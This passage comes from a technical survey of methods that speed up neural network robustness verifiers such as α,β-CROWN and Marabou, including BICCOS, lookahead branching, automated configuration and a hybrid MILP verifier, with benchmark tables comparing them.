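BICCOS produced most of the gain on the three smaller networks, and clipping contributed more on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. On the CIFAR-10 version of CNN-A-Adv, adding clipping to β-CROWN cut the mean time per proved image from 5.3 seconds to 1.4 but didn't change the share of images proved.

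The BICCOS figure for CNN-B-Adv is lower than the 54.5% in the paper that introduced BICCOS. Its lead over β-CROWN on this network was 7 percentage points in that paper and 4 in the later one, although the two papers share authors. Different settings or hardware may explain the difference, and other evaluators should not count on the larger gain.

A smaller search tree does not always mean a shorter run. On a control benchmark, complete clipping cut the number of subproblems by 96% but the running time by only 27%. On a benchmark of networks used in computer systems, it halved the number of subproblems but raised the running time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. Relaxed clipping took about 1,170 seconds on the same benchmark.

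### Choosing better splits

α,β-CROWN's standard branching rule gives every unstable neuron a quick score, simulates a split at each of the most promising ones, and chooses the one with the best result. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, extended the simulation to a second level of splits. This takes longer, so they used it only for the first five rounds, where a poor choice affects the most subproblems. In each round they compared 15 candidates by the score

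S₀ + 0.5 × S⁺S⁻ / (S⁺ + S⁻ + 1),

where S₀ measures the benefit of the split itself, and S⁺ and S⁻ measure the progress in its two branches. The fraction favours splits that help both branches. It is about 2.3 if both values are 5, but only 0.8 if they are 9 and 1.

The paper's headline figure of up to 57% more solved instances comes from Marabou, a verifier that runs on CPUs. On a benchmark whose properties cover unusually large input regions, lookahead raised the number solved from 30 to 47 out of 235 when Marabou used an older branching rule. With the rule that Davis and colleagues consider Marabou's best, lookahead raised the number from 19 to 24.

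The gains were much smaller in α,β-CROWN, which already looked one split ahead. Lookahead solved 619 of 1,072 instances instead of 617, and reduced the mean time on solved instances by 4% to 22%, depending on the network. This saving has little effect on the total running time when many instances time out. On CIFAR-100, the mean for solved instances fell from 19.5 seconds to 16.5, but 88 of the 200 instances remained unsolved. If those all ran to the 360-second limit, the total running time fell by only 1%.

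The simulated splits can also show that the state of one neuron forces the state of another. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a method that stores these implications and reuses them during the search. On four CIFAR and TinyImageNet benchmarks, the method let α,β-CROWN prove more instances in less time on average, and the lookahead took 0.2% to 6% of the running time.

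### Choosing better settings

α,β-CROWN has many settings, including the batch size, the branching rule, the number of steps for adjusting α, and the time allotted to a MILP solver. Developers usually choose these by hand. Automated configuration leaves the choice to a program that tries many combinations on a set of training instances.

König tested different configurations for verifiers that use MILP solvers. No single configuration improved the mean running time significantly, because a configuration could be 500 times faster than the default on one instance and time out on another. König therefore combined several configurations that worked well on different instances. This reduced the number of timeouts, and on the small ACAS Xu networks it cut CPU time by a factor of 2.97.

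Kaulen and Hoos have since applied the idea to α,β-CROWN in *Automated algorithm configuration of α,β-CROWN* (2026). König's gains may not carry over, since α,β-CROWN does most of its computation outside a MILP solver. The search for good settings also takes computing time, because it runs the verifier repeatedly on instances that are slow to solve. As with early stopping, that time is easier to recover on a large test set.

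### Many small MILP problems

Liao and colleagues built a hybrid verifier that runs α,β-CROWN for 10 seconds on small networks and 30 seconds on larger ones. It passes the undecided images to a second stage, which uses Gurobi to solve many small MILPs instead of a few large ones.

Each problem computes the range of one neuron. It encodes a few earlier neurons exactly, with a yes/no variable each, and uses the linear relaxation for the rest. With K exact neurons, the solver considers at most 2^K combinations. The verifier works through the network layer by layer, so the tight ranges from one layer improve the problems in the next. Neurons in the same layer do not depend on one another, so the verifier can compute their ranges in parallel.

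The result depends on which neurons the verifier encodes exactly. To choose them, it first solves the problem with every neuron relaxed, which requires only one linear program. It then checks where the solution cheats, meaning where a neuron's output differs from the true ReLU of its input. For a neuron in the layer directly before the target, the score is

weight × (output in the relaxed solution − ReLU(input in the relaxed solution)),

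where the weight is the strength of the neuron's connection to the target, and the solver is looking for the target's upper bound. For neurons further back, the verifier estimates how correcting the output would change the layers in between. It encodes the neurons with the highest scores exactly.

In the one-pixel example, the relaxed solution has its lowest margin, −0.25, at x = 1. Neuron a outputs 1.5 there instead of 1, so its score is 0.5. Neuron b correctly outputs 0, so its score is 0. Encoding neuron a exactly raises the bound by 0.5, to 0.25, which proves the property. Liao and colleagues proved that a neuron's score is never below the true improvement from encoding that one neuron exactly, so encoding only a neuron with a score of 0 would not improve the relaxed bound.

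On one CIFAR-10 image, four neurons chosen by this score gave ranges about as tight as 24 chosen by an earlier rule based only on the width of a neuron's range and the size of its weight. On the digit classifiers, the verifier uses an exact encoding for at least 48 neurons in each second-layer problem, but for fewer in deeper layers, where the problems are larger.

The next table shows the share of images left undecided, with the mean time per image in brackets. The middle column gives results for β-CROWN after a MILP solver has tightened its ranges. This tightening was practical only on the four smallest networks.

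| Network | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s limit | β-CROWN with MILP ranges | Hybrid verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 5×100 | 50% (1,026 s) | 13% (92 s) | 13% (46 s) |
| Digits 5×200 | 46% (930 s) | 9% (80 s) | 8% (71 s) |
| Digits 8×100 | 58% (1,163 s) | 21% (102 s) | 15% (61 s) |
| Digits 8×200 | 54% (1,083 s) | 16% (83 s) | 8% (78 s) |
| Digits 6×500 | 50% (1,002 s) | – | 10% (402 s) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 20% (373 s) | – | 11% (417 s) |

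The hybrid verifier left 8% to 15% of the images undecided, while α,β-CROWN alone left 20% to 58%. On the four smallest networks, however, β-CROWN with MILP ranges is a stronger competitor than α,β-CROWN alone, and the hybrid leads it by zero to eight percentage points.

The second stage also took far less time per extra proof than running α,β-CROWN with a longer limit. On 5×100, it certified 44 more images at about 90 seconds each, whereas raising α,β-CROWN's limit from 30 to 2,000 seconds had taken 5.6 hours per extra image. On CNN-B-Adv, it certified 11 of the 22 images it received, at about one hour per proof instead of five. The second stage runs on 20 CPU threads, so an evaluator could use the GPU for other images at the same time.

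Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, also reserved the slower method for a few neurons, computing multi-neuron constraints only for those selected by a branching rule. Marabou then solved 49% more instances in 17% less time, but the tests covered only fully connected digit classifiers.

### How the approaches compare

The table compares each approach with the verifier it was meant to improve. All the results except those in the row on automated configuration are for α,β-CROWN or its β-CROWN algorithm.

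| Approach | Running time | Images or instances decided | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 78% less, before the cost of training runs | 0.3% of solved instances lost | Simulation on 11 benchmarks |
| BICCOS | About the same on the digit network | 1 to 5 points more | Small networks and selected competition instances |
| Clipping added to BICCOS | Less per proved image on CNN-B-Adv | 0 to 5 points more | The same networks and instances |
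| Lookahead | 4% to 22% less on solved instances | 2 more of 1,072 | Six image benchmarks |
| Automated configuration | 66% less CPU time on ACAS Xu | Fewer timeouts | MILP-based verifiers |
| Hybrid MILP | 60% to 96% less on digits, 12% more on CNN-B-Adv | 9 to 46 points fewer undecided | 100 images per network |

Early stopping is the clearest way to save time at nearly the same certified accuracy, and it helps most on networks with many timeouts. Lookahead saves too little time to change the total GPU time for a test set noticeably. BICCOS and clipping mainly raise certified accuracy at the same time limit. They are also the easiest to adopt because α,β-CROWN already includes both. Ladner and colleagues list BICCOS among the methods that verifier builds on.

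The hybrid verifier has the largest gains, but the evidence for it is also the narrowest. On the digit classifiers, it improves both accuracy and running time. The largest network on which it made a difference has 16,634 neurons, and on the one network trained for certification, α,β-CROWN had already decided every image. It is unknown whether the hybrid verifier would settle many of the timeouts in Kaulen's survey of certified networks.

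An evaluator could combine these approaches, for example by stopping hopeless α,β-CROWN runs early and sending those images to the MILP stage. The combined savings would be smaller than the sum of the separate savings, because better bounds would leave fewer timeouts for early stopping to shorten. Early stopping would also need new training runs, since a classifier trained on the old verifier's searches may misclassify the improved verifier's searches.
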